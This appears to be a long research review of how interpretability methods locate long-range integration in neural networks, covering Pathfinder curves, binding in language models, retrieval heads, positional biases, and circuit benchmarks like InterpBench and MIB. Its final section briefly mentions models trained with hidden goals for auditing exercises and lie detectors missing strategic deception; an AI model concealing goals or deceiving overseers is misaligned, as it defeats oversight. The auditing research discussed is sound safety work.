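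Hybrid models alternate layers of linear and full attention to compensate for the weakness in recall. Poli and colleagues found that about 25% attention worked best in theirs. There is less evidence from newer hybrids. Allen-Zhu suggests that they keep some attention because they need it for retrieval, but didn't train any to test this. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) notes that designers often assume that a linear model that does better alone will also make a better hybrid. This may not hold if the attention layers do most of the recall, in which case a synthetic test of the linear part alone would be a poor guide to the whole model.

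### Why recall was the better guide

Recall tasks test whether a model can find earlier information by its content, which text constantly requires and fixed convolutions do badly. In flattened Pathfinder, the most useful offsets are the same in every image (one position for horizontal neighbours and 32 for vertical ones), so a design like S4 can build them into its weights. In text, the last mention of a name may be 10 tokens back or 500, so the model has to use the content to locate it, and direct lookup makes this easy.

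In *Tasklets* (2026), a comparison of 24 designs on 16 synthetic tasks, most diagonal linear recurrent networks struggled with recall and copying. This class includes the simple recurrence that nearly matched S4 after pretraining. Attention did well on recall and copying but scored close to zero on tasks that require keeping track of a changing state, where nonlinear recurrent networks did much better. Tracing a curve step by step resembles state tracking more than recall, and predicting ordinary text may rarely benefit from long chains of steps. Even Allen-Zhu's largest models mostly scored close to chance on questions that required combining two stated facts.

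The comparison also favors recall because Arora and colleagues redesigned that task after seeing which tokens real models got wrong. Nobody has adjusted Pathfinder in this way to match the errors of language models. A fairer comparison would fix both tasks in advance and then train new model designs on text. It would still test only competence, not where or how a language model connects distant pieces of text.

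## How language models connect distant pieces of text

The most direct comparison would be to take a mechanism found on Pathfinder, predict what it should look like in text, and search for it inside a language model. We found no experiment that does this, so our comparison is indirect. Researchers have used separate text tasks to study how language models connect distant words. We can compare where and how those connections form with what was found for curves and objects.

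### Marks that tie a person to a place

Suppose a language model reads "Alice lives in the capital of France. Bob lives in the capital of Thailand." To say which city Bob lives in, it has to connect Bob with Thailand, not France. Researchers call this binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies it mainly in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters.

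They proposed that the model marks both members of a pair as belonging together. The activations at the name *e* and the country *a* of pair *k* would then be sums:

name: *f*(*e*) + *b*(*k*)

country: *g*(*a*) + *c*(*k*)

The first term encodes the specific name or country, and the second, called the binding vector, encodes which pair it belongs to. To answer a question about Bob, the model would fetch the country whose binding vector encodes the same pair as Bob's.

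Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the marks. They estimated the difference *c*(2) − *c*(1) by averaging over many examples, added it to the activation at "France" and subtracted it from the activation at "Thailand". If the account is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok. The table gives the share of answers that still matched the original text:

| Marks swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
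|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Countries, using random vectors of the same length | 98% | 100% |

Accuracy recovers because swapping both sets of marks restores the original pairs. The random vectors show that not every disturbance of this size confuses the model.

The marks don't simply encode a word's position in the text. When the researchers edited the position information so that the two names gradually swapped places, the answers barely changed.

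The marks also carried over between tasks. With three pairs, erasing the marks reduced accuracy to about chance (33%). Adding back vectors measured on the same task raised accuracy to 88%. Vectors from a task about fruits raised it to 80%, those from a task about coloured shapes to 71%, and those from short biographies to only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

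A binding vector is much like the mark that the dashes of a curve must share for direct lookup to work in Pathfinder. It also resembles the same-object signal in vision transformers, which Li and colleagues decoded by multiplying projections of two activations. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that attention heads compare binding vectors using the same kind of product.

However, the resemblance is only partial. "Alice" and "France" are in the same sentence, so giving them a common mark is a local operation, and the long-range step is the lookup from the question. In Pathfinder, the hard part is giving a common mark to dashes that are far apart.

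Vision-language models seem to use comparable marks. According to *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025), these models use an object's location in the image as an index that keeps its features together. Cui, Prakash and Messica (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found that most of the information about how objects are arranged comes from the vision encoder and is spread over all the image tokens, including those for the background. The language model also adds marks, but these play a secondary role. On COCO photographs, strengthening the encoder's signal corrected some of the models' errors. Both studies concern the arrangement of separate objects, and neither tests whether models can tell that marks in an image form one curve.

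### What changes in longer lists

Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments had only two or three pairs. Later work on similarly short lists suggested that the model identifies which pair a question is about by its place in the list, such as second, and then retrieves the answer from the pair in that place. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) calls this the positional mechanism. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) calls the pair's place its "order-ID", which is clearer because "position" could also mean a count of tokens. *Mixing Mechanisms* tested whether this account holds for lists of up to 20 groups.

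Their method was activation patching with texts in which different mechanisms lead to different answers. In one example, the original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. The second text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second text into the model's run on the first. The new answer shows what information that activation carried:

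| Information in the copied activation | New answer |
|---|---|
| The second group (positional mechanism) | jam |
| The name "Ann" (lexical mechanism) | ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" (reflexive mechanism) | pie |
| None of these | tea |

A language model needs the pointer because its attention only reaches backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, which comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model uses a pointer that an earlier lookup retrieved, because it can't search for a name marked with "tea".

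With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone for groups at the beginning and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. The other two mechanisms accounted for many of the rest, and answers that fit none of the three clustered around the group the positional mechanism pointed to. This somewhat resembles the results from Hong and colleagues' wire drawings, where wrong answers often came from an adjacent wire. The positional mechanism's weakening in the middle grew steadily as the list lengthened from 3 groups to 20. The overall pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

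Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tried to predict the model's output from all three mechanisms together. Their formula gives each group *i* a score:

*Y*ᵢ = *w*₁ *N*(*i*; *P*, σ²) + *w*₂ [*i* = *L*] + *w*₃ [*i* = *R*]

*P*, *L* and *R* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. *N* is a bell curve centred on *P*, whose width σ is greatest for groups in the middle. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to Gemma-2-2B's, where 1 means identical probabilities. An account using only the positional mechanism scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely.

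That comparison makes the older account look worse than it is. The account puts all the probability on a single group, which the measure penalizes heavily when the model's own output is spread out. The positional term alone, when allowed to blur, scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word the question asked for. The lexical and reflexive terms without it scored 0.67 or 0.68. The short-list account was therefore more incomplete than wrong, and order was still the most informative single cue.

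The patched texts also make the mechanisms point to different groups, which ordinary text doesn't do. When the researchers made two of them point to the same group, the model consistently chose it. So the imprecision in the middle need not cause errors in normal use.

To make the task more like real text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. The mix of mechanisms hardly changed when this made the text ten times longer. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal almost vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

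This is the closest example in language of a finding from a small synthetic task changing as the input grows. The early experiments were sound, but their lists were short enough for a single mechanism to handle. A study of curves with 14 dashes could similarly mislead about much longer outlines.

Work from 2026 suggests that the mix depends on more than length. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found a similar blur between neighbours when a text described removing an object from a box, but much less when the prompt began with two worked examples. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) used the same kind of patching to measure how the mix depends on how a model encodes token positions. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that one token could carry separate marks for the current entity and the previous one, although the models made only limited use of the second.

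*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) comes closest to linking vision with text. Also training a language model on images made its binding less positional and more symbolic, and existing vision-language models differed in the same way from the language models they were built on. The strategy varied with the vision encoder and the random starting point of training. Learning from images can therefore change how a model connects items, but this result is no reason to expect the specific mechanism that Pathfinder isolates.

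These steps can be located fairly clearly in Gemma-2-2B. The words in the list hold the positional and lexical marks in layers 12 to 19 and the reflexive pointer in layers 6 to 12. The last token collects the relevant information from the question in layers 11 to 16, and blocking its attention to the queried word in those layers reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%. In layers 16 to 18, the last token then holds the information that selects the answer. Retrieval began at the same layer across tasks within a given model, but that layer differed between models. DINOv2's same-object signal also emerges in the middle layers, but other vision transformers differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

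### Retrieval heads

Patching the last token shows what information it carries, but not which attention heads moved that information there. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for these heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid a sentence, such as one recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park, in a long unrelated text and asked the model about the sentence.

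A head counts as copying a token if, as the model writes its answer, the token the head attends to most is in the hidden sentence and is the same token the model writes next. The head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that it copies in this way, so a head that copies 9 of 10 tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head.

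Only about 3% to 6% of heads in the tested models passed this threshold, while 45% to 73% never copied anything. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, reduced every model's score on the hidden-sentence test to below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. The models still wrote fluent answers without their retrieval heads, but the answers were incomplete or invented.

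Retrieval heads also mattered in a more realistic task, answering questions about recent news articles. Masking them lowered Mistral-7B's F1 score by 9.2% in one setting and 23.1% in another, while masking random heads had no significant effect. This is better evidence of where integration happens than we have for continuity heads in vision transformers, which nobody has yet ablated while testing grouping on photographs.

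Mostly the same heads handled retrieval after further training. The scores of individual heads in a base model correlated at above 0.8 with those in versions later trained for chat or longer texts. Between model families, the correlation was below 0.1, but this is weak evidence about whether families retrieve at similar depths. The heads within a layer have no fixed order, so there is no reason for head 7 in one model to match head 7 in another.

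Later work has questioned whether a fixed list of heads describes retrieval well. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded which heads copied at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads copied at any one token, but 238 copied at some point. Masking the heads active at each token damaged retrieval far more than masking an equal number from the fixed list, which included some heads that were idle at that token and left out others that were active.

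Lin and colleagues' measurements seem to show that a fixed list of the top 100 heads includes nearly all the active ones, although they also conclude that even a longer fixed list would miss most of them. They measured overlap as the number of heads shared by the list and the active set, divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.35 for the top 20 heads and only 0.12 for the top 100. But if 13 heads are active and all of them are in the top 100, the overlap is still only 0.13. The reported average, 0.1236, is 95% of the highest possible average, 0.1297. So about a tenth of the heads accounts for nearly all the copying, although different heads in that group are active at different tokens.

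More seriously, the original score detects only literal copying, so a head that finds the right passage for the model to paraphrase scores zero. *DySCO* (2026) therefore uses a newer method that picks heads by how much attention they direct from the question to the relevant text, measured on realistic long tasks. The older score is still used, for example in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which tries to improve models by optimising the heads identified by the score.

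### Heads learned from synthetic text

The question that Tartaglini and Lepori asked about drawings and photographs has a counterpart in text: do synthetic training texts engage the same heads as real ones? Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, fine-tuned the attention heads of two language models to handle 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000. They used either real examples of a task or synthetic ones of varying realism. The least realistic versions contained no ordinary language, only lookups in lists and dictionaries of random four-character strings. These are the F1 scores of Llama-3-8B on the real tasks:

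| Fine-tuning data | One fact in many documents | Three linked facts | Two documents that support a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Random strings | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Best synthetic set | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Real examples | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Fine-tuning on synthetic data hardly helped on the first task, but on two others it nearly matched fine-tuning on real data. Making the synthetic data more realistic didn't reliably improve results. On the first task, fine-tuning on the most realistic synthetic set gave a score of 0.31, worse than no fine-tuning.

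The retrieval heads explained the results better than the realism of the text did. The heads that models learned from synthetic data overlapped strongly with those learned from real data, and the more closely their scores matched, the better the model did on the real task. But a good match wasn't sufficient, because synthetic data often trained the right heads less effectively. A weak model improved when the researchers patched in a strong model's activations for the heads the two shared.

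In language models, a synthetic task can identify the attention heads that are also used on real text and still poorly predict how well a model performs there. The evidence for shared heads is stronger than in vision because it includes interventions and scores on real tasks. However, findings are more likely to carry over for fact retrieval than for grouping. Synthetic and real retrieval both require the model to find a matching item and copy it, whereas a model grouping parts of a photographed object can use colour and texture instead of the outline.

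### How distance affects performance

Language models do worse when relevant information is in certain places. Three studies measured different kinds of distance.

*Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) varied the space between ten relevant items in a text of about 32,000 tokens. The spacing ranged from adjacent items to items spread evenly through the text, about 3,600 tokens apart (32,000 / 9). As the gaps grew, performance on the two retrieval tasks, finding table entries and finding passages, dropped sharply at first and then more slowly. On a coding task, it fluctuated by 20% to 30%. Larger Qwen 2.5 models showed much the same trend as smaller ones. The models tested date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

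The shape of that decline suggests that distance may not be the main cause. The first step between the 16 levels of spacing moved the ten items from adjacent positions to roughly 240 tokens apart, so the model had to look in ten places instead of one. Later steps only widened the gaps, and they lowered performance less. A model that fetches each item separately would have trouble with ten places whatever the distance between them. A test that started with short gaps between the items, instead of placing them side by side, would separate the effect of distance from the effect of the number of places.

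Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, kept the relevant sentences together and moved the block to the beginning, middle or end of the text. They measured length relative to the context window, the longest input a model accepts. When the text filled up to about half the window, six models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens did worst with information in the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". In fuller windows, accuracy for the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below, while accuracy for the end held up. Performance followed a simple distance pattern only in these fuller windows, where information was easier to use the closer it was to the end. The same-object signal in images, by contrast, weakens steadily from one patch to the next.

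Most of this effect seems to arise when the model looks up the facts. For each reasoning question, Veseli and colleagues also asked a simpler one about a fact it depended on. When a model got the simpler question wrong, its accuracy on the reasoning question was between 35% and 52%, roughly chance on yes-or-no questions. When it got the simpler one right, accuracy was 72% to 82% and depended much less on where the facts appeared in the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that models may have trouble with facts in the middle because the positional mechanism is less precise there and the lexical mechanism weakens in long texts.

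These studies used models trained on far more short connections than long ones. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) removed that imbalance with artificial languages of six letters. In each language, letters come in groups of three. The first is random, and fixed steps through the alphabet determine the other two. Steps of one and then two might give "a b d", and steps of three and then one might give "c f a". In an easy language, these groups come one after another. A harder language interleaves them, giving "a c b f d a", so the letter just before "b" is uninformative and the model has to look two places back. With more groups interleaved, it has to look up to nine places back.

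The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on these languages. Every model ended within 1% of the best possible loss, whatever the distance. But the interleaved languages took longer to learn, and the delay generally grew with distance. DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in hidden tokens, showed no such delay. McInnerney and colleagues suspect that GPT-2's bias comes from predicting text in order, although the two models also encode positions differently.

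So distance slowed learning but didn't limit what the model could eventually learn. This resembles the history of Path-X, where Transformers failed until researchers changed the training method. But the experiment covers only short, fixed distances. An attention head can learn to attend exactly nine tokens back, which doesn't help it find a name that may be anywhere in a long document.

### Text that requires more than one lookup

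All the findings so far fit direct lookup or a short series of lookups. The reflexive mechanism needs one more lookup than the lexical mechanism because the queried word must first fetch the pointer. The number of lookups doesn't grow with the distance between the words in either mechanism.

In Pathfinder, distance and the number of links usually increase together, but in text they can vary separately. A model may need only two lookups to connect facts that lie 100,000 tokens apart. A short paragraph can name Ann's manager, her manager's manager and so on through 13 links, and a model that follows the chain one link at a time needs 13 steps. Serial spread would therefore matter in text with long chains, where each link determines what to look for next. Examples include chains of variable assignments in a program, routes through a network, and objects that move repeatedly from one box to another.

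Small transformers trained on such tasks don't all learn the same procedure. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes earlier work by Brinkmann and colleagues in which a six-layer model, trained to find paths through binary trees, learned to repeat one step in each layer. This is the closest thing in text to serial spread. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), a model learned to store at each point of a graph the set of points reachable from it. It merged these sets from layer to layer, so its reach grew exponentially, much as in Merrill and Sabharwal's doubling construction. A model can therefore learn such a procedure through training, but it needed suitable examples, and larger graphs remained difficult for models of any size.

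Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can decide whether points are connected in networks up to 3ᴸ links across. Three layers would cover 27 links, more than the 13 in the longest standard Pathfinder curve. Training on networks within this limit leads the model to learn the general procedure, while training on larger ones leads it towards a shortcut based on how many links each point has. A small model's failure on long chains may therefore be due as much to its training set as to its architecture.

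Large pretrained models show less sign of stepwise processing inside their layers, as Csordás and colleagues found for Llama 3.1. Some models also have trouble following changes, even in short texts. On Veseli's box puzzles without filler, Llama-3.1-70B correctly answered every question about a stated fact, but only 60% of questions about a box's final contents. Llama-3.3-70B answered 88% of the final-contents questions correctly. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, removing an object from one box also lowered that object's score in answers about other boxes, which we wouldn't expect if the model updated each box separately.

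A language model can get around its limited number of layers by writing out intermediate steps, because each new step can look up the result of the previous one, however long the chain. Wu and colleagues found that masking retrieval heads clearly lowered Mistral-7B's performance when it reasoned in writing, but made little difference when it answered the same benchmark questions directly. Written reasoning is a form of serial spread in which the text carries the label from one step to the next. Searching the layers for this process would reveal only the separate lookups.

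## Whether these tasks make integration too easy to locate, and what they are still good for

Experimenters often report that a network trained on synthetic images integrates information in a small part of the network, such as a few heads or one kind of connection. The task may be so narrow that the network needs fewer places to integrate information than a large model would. Or integration may be spread out in the small network too, and the method finds only part of it. Better methods can find the parts that were missed, but only experiments on the large model can show whether integration is more spread out there.

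### One cue and one task

Pathfinder removes colour, texture and familiar shape as cues, whereas in a photograph of a dog on a sofa, these cues usually match the dog's outline.

Suppose that outline, colour and texture each give the right answer in 80% of cases, that they fail independently, and that a model succeeds if any one of them works. With all three cues, it is right on 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% of photographs. Removing the heads that follow outlines lowers this to 1 − 0.2² = 96%, a drop of 3.2 percentage points. On drawings where the outline is the only cue, removing the same heads lowers accuracy from 80% to zero. The heads do the same thing in both cases, but they seem indispensable on the drawings because the model has no other cue to use.

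Real cues don't fail independently, so the true gap is probably smaller, but the direction of the effect is well supported. When Kim and colleagues drew the two letters of cABC in different shades, every network they tested did well, regardless of which connections it had.

Training on a single task has a similar effect. Networks needed different connections for Pathfinder and cABC, so a network trained on only one of them will seem to have one place for grouping. A model trained on photographs or text has to handle inputs like those in both tasks, and many others, with the same components. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges this limit in its own small networks, each of which performs one task. It leaves one popular method out of its tests because the networks have too few features to show superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions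 by letting them overlap.

How much this matters for grouping is unknown. One could train the same architecture on Pathfinder alone and again on Pathfinder plus several other tasks, then compare how many attention heads must be removed before Pathfinder accuracy falls halfway to chance.

### Pairs of images that differ in one dash

Activation patching compares two runs of a network and can only highlight places where the runs differ. For example, a network might check each of the 13 links in a curve of 14 dashes with a separate unit and answer "connected" if no link is broken. If one run uses the full curve and the other uses a copy without dash 7, only the units for links 6–7 and 7–8 differ. Copying the activations of any of the other 11 units between runs changes nothing, so patching highlights 2 of the 13 units, although the network uses all of them on every image.

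Removing a different dash would highlight different units, so an experimenter who always breaks the curve in the middle will report a narrow site. Varying the position of the gap and combining the results will show the whole set of units.

Photographs have the opposite problem. Żukowska and colleagues point out that information about an object is spread over many patches, so an experimenter can't corrupt a single token as in text. They instead erased the whole object, which removes its outline, colour and texture together. Locating a site by removing a dash therefore tests something different from locating one by removing a zebra, even in the same model.

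### Choosing the top five heads

Researchers often score every head and study the highest-scoring few, which produces a short list even if integration is spread across many heads. If the scores of 144 heads were pure noise, the top five would still average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. Researchers can guard against this by choosing heads on one set of images and measuring their effect on another.

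Continuity heads' scores agree between drawings and photographs, so they are not pure noise. The five-head cutoff is a bigger problem. Tartaglini and Lepori ablated five heads in total for each probe, but they say in *I Walk the Line* that many models have far more than five plausible ones. Suppose 15 of the 48 heads in the first four layers follow outlines. A random set of five would then contain at least one of them about 86% of the time, and 1.6 on average. The cutoff can make a function look confined to five heads while hiding how much those heads matter, because the random sets do some of the same damage. Tartaglini and Lepori suggest that choosing heads differently for each layer might reveal a larger effect.

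### Two interchangeable heads

Large models can also have several components that do the same job. Suppose a large model answers a grouping question correctly 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its heads A and B both carry the signal that two patches belong together, and later layers need it from only one of them. In a small model, only head A carries the signal.

| Heads removed | Large model | Small model |
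|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| A | 95% | 50% |
| B | 95% | (no such head) |
| A and B | 50% | (no such head) |

In the small model, removing one head reveals the full effect of 45 points. In the large model, removing heads one at a time suggests that neither A nor B matters. Both would rank below some unrelated head whose removal costs a single point. The effect appears only when both are gone, and we can measure it as an interaction, where *E* is the loss of accuracy:

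*E*(A and B) − *E*(A) − *E*(B) = 45 − 0 − 0 = 45

If the losses from the two heads simply added up, the result would be zero.

Patching in the other direction gives a different picture. The experimenter starts from a run that lacks the signal and restores one head at a time. Restoring A alone brings accuracy back to 95%, and so does restoring B alone, so this method finds both. But it fails when two heads each supply a part that the model needs, such as two stretches of one curve. These are the changes in accuracy in the two cases:

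| Intervention | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one | 0 | −45 |
| Remove both | −45 | −45 |
| Restore one | +45 | 0 |
| Restore both | +45 | +45 |

An experimenter who uses only one direction will therefore miss one kind of arrangement completely.

Many automatic methods for finding circuits remove components one at a time and leave out any that seem unnecessary. If components A and B do the same job, such a method tests A, finds no loss of accuracy and drops it. When it then tests B, accuracy collapses, so it keeps B. In the reverse order it would keep A. Either way, the resulting circuit works but omits half of the places where the model does the job. This may partly explain why Żukowska and colleagues' circuits for one class varied from run to run.

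In another arrangement, called self-repair, B does nothing until A is missing, so nobody could find B by watching the intact model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists self-repair among the obstacles to a complete account of large models, because it prevents experimenters from getting clean information from interventions. The post gives no measurements of self-repair. We also found no study that removes grouping heads from a large vision model in pairs, so it isn't clear how redundant grouping is.

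Testing every combination of attention heads quickly becomes impractical. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Researchers need a shorter list of candidates, and drawn images are one way to get it.

### Networks with a known circuit

When a method identifies a site in a large model, researchers have no known answer to check it against. Gupta and colleagues therefore built 86 small transformers whose circuits they knew in advance, 85 from short programs and one from a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had described in GPT-2.

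To train such a network, researchers assign each step of a reference program to a component of the network. They run the network on two inputs, copy the component's activation from one run into the other, and make the same swap in the program. They then train the network to give the program's answer after the swap. Suppose the program triples *x* and then adds 2. On *x* = 1 it gives 5. If we replace the tripled value with the one from a run on *x* = 4, the program gives 12 + 2 = 14. The network must also give 14 when the activation of the component assigned to the tripling step is copied from its run on *x* = 4 into its run on *x* = 1.

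This check can miss unassigned components that affect the answer. For example, one extra head could add *x* and another subtract it, so that they cancel out in every test of the assigned component. Copying the head that adds *x* from the run on 4 would still change the answer from 5 to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. Gupta and colleagues found that unassigned components did affect the answers of networks trained in the older way. To fix this, they also penalised any change in the answer when they swapped an unassigned component.

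They then scored five localisation methods on 16 of the networks by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. ACDC, which removes connections one after another and measures the effect, did significantly better than a method that learns which components to mask (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on circuits worked out by hand found no significant difference between the two. A fast method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients did poorly, but a refined version was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

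Part of this ranking may come from how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. The networks' gradients were very small, which they suggest may explain why some gradient-based methods did worse. Whether the circuits count as "known" also depends on the type of ablation. Replacing activations outside the circuit with averages had no effect, but setting some of them to zero did. Gupta and colleagues say that the circuits may not be entirely correct, or that setting activations to zero may be unreliable, as many researchers believe.

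They describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that can't find circuits in these networks won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. The argument isn't conclusive, because a gradient method could fail here because of the unusual gradients and still work elsewhere. More importantly, success here doesn't show that a method can detect redundancy. The training makes the answer follow the assigned component whenever the experimenter swaps it, so no other component can stand in for it. These networks are the easiest case for localisation because each step has exactly one site. A harder test would be to train networks with two interchangeable copies of a step and check which methods report both.

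### Ranking methods on larger models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, described in *MIB* (2025), extends these comparisons to language models of up to 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Nobody knows the true circuits of these models, so the benchmark scores most circuits by faithfulness. A common definition is

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

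where *m* measures performance and "nothing" means that the model runs with every connection corrupted. If the whole model scores 4, the corrupted one 0 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 0.75. The benchmark computes this for circuits of many sizes and combines the results, which rewards methods that find small circuits that work.

Faithfulness doesn't show whether a circuit is complete. In the example with interchangeable heads, a circuit containing only A or only B has a faithfulness of 1. A method that always omits the second head therefore scores 1 with a smaller circuit, so the metric may even favour it.

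One part of the benchmark uses a known answer from InterpBench. The best method had an AUROC of 0.81, and a random ranking had 0.44. Random rankings average 0.5, so small differences on this test probably mean little. Patching each connection separately, which one might expect to be the gold standard, scored only 0.28, which means it ranked false connections above true ones more often than not.

*MIB* notes that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many at once. ACDC's good result in Gupta's tests fits this explanation, because ACDC measures the effect of each removal with the earlier removals still in place. However, the two comparisons differ in other ways, and a below-chance score on such a small test could have a cause specific to the network.

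*MIB* also looks for variables inside the models, such as the digit that a person carries when adding 27 and 35. None of the methods clearly found a carried digit. Because we don't know how the models add, we can't tell whether the methods missed the digit or the models add without carrying one.

The benchmark makes results comparable by fixing the contrasting inputs, including random circuits as controls and keeping some test data private. In a 2025 competition on the benchmark, combining several methods worked well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). However, this filter could discard interchangeable heads if their measured contribution varies from one sample to another.

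### What drawn curves add

The program that draws Pathfinder images records which dashes belong to which curve, so a probe can have exact labels for any pair of patches. It doesn't record how a trained network reaches its answer, which is known for the networks in InterpBench. Researchers could combine the two approaches by using Gupta's method to train one network to trace curves by serial spread and another by repeated doubling. They could then test whether probes and ablations can distinguish the two networks. If these methods can't, there is little reason to trust them to distinguish the same procedures in a model trained on photographs.

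Drawings also let an experimenter vary one thing at a time. A photograph with a longer object usually also has different colours, more occlusion and a different background. In a drawing, the experimenter can lengthen the curve while keeping the number and length of the distractors the same, although the standard Pathfinder settings change all three together. The experimenter can then check whether a supposed integration site matters more as distance increases, or matters just as much for adjacent dashes, in which case it is doing something else.

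Synthetic tasks also make it practical to train a network many times, which researchers can rarely afford to do with large models. Gupta's networks took about one to eight hours each to train on a single graphics card. If grouping occurs at the same relative depth in all of 20 networks trained from different random starting points, we can be 95% confident that it would do so in at least 86% of such networks, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. With a single pretrained model, that lower bound is 5%. Repeated training therefore helps distinguish a regular result of an architecture and its task from an accident of one run, but it doesn't show what another training set would produce.

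### The dispute over toy problems

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what computations the parts of a network perform, disagree about how much to invest in small, artificial tasks. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, has both criticized such tasks and set them. In February 2023 he published two trained networks and challenged others to recover the rules he had used to label their training data. One was a small convolutional network that classified handwritten digits, and the other was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two categories.

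Casper reports in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that others solved both challenges. Those who solved the second explained how the network worked but didn't recover the labelling rule, so he accepted their solution with some reservations. Knowing the rule behind the data is evidently different from knowing the network's procedure, and the same caution applies to Pathfinder.

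Casper nevertheless criticises the field's reliance on such tasks. Commenting as scasper, he complained of "a lot of unproductive work on toy problems", which he blamed on a failure to see that explaining a network amounts to finding or translating a program, a problem other fields already study. Researchers also choose the toy problems themselves, and success on a task chosen for its clean solution is weak evidence about behaviour that wasn't selected this way. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Casper said that interpretability should mainly help engineers find and fix bugs, but he didn't deny that basic discoveries are useful.

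Defenders of toy problems reply that researchers without large computers can work on them, and that they isolate one difficulty at a time. Solutions that don't scale can be discarded with little lost. Toy problems are also good practice. In the Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, for example, people work out how small networks do things like count the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. A more ambitious defence is that understanding a small mechanism thoroughly can lead to theories that nobody could have planned for. This has happened often in science, but it is hard to use as a reason for choosing one toy problem over another.

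*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the search for deep causal theories, but recommends analysing problems that matter rather than choosing only toy problems to illustrate a method in the hope that someone else will apply it.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has coauthors from several sides, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Casper. They agree that the methods need conceptual and practical improvements before many of the hoped-for benefits can follow. This supports testing methods where the answer is known, but it doesn't settle how much effort should go into toy tasks.

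Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for measuring progress on concrete tasks connected to safety. Its list of settings that are useful from many points of view omits toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and models deliberately trained to misbehave. The post says that results in these settings may be quirks that won't generalise. It doesn't rule such projects out, but asks for a more convincing goal and a better test of progress towards it.

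The post also uses artificial models when it needs a known answer. One of its examples of good research is an exercise in which one group trained a hidden goal into a model and another group tried to discover it. It adds that work on models unlike future systems is useful mostly for showing which methods succeed, and less for what it reveals about those models. This applies fairly well to Pathfinder, because success on drawn curves makes a method more credible, but knowing which layer does the integration in a network trained on those curves is of little use by itself.

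Google DeepMind warns that researchers can overfit to a test. A lie detector that catches only open admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. A localisation method that assumes one site per function could do very well on InterpBench and still fail on a model that performs the same function at several sites.

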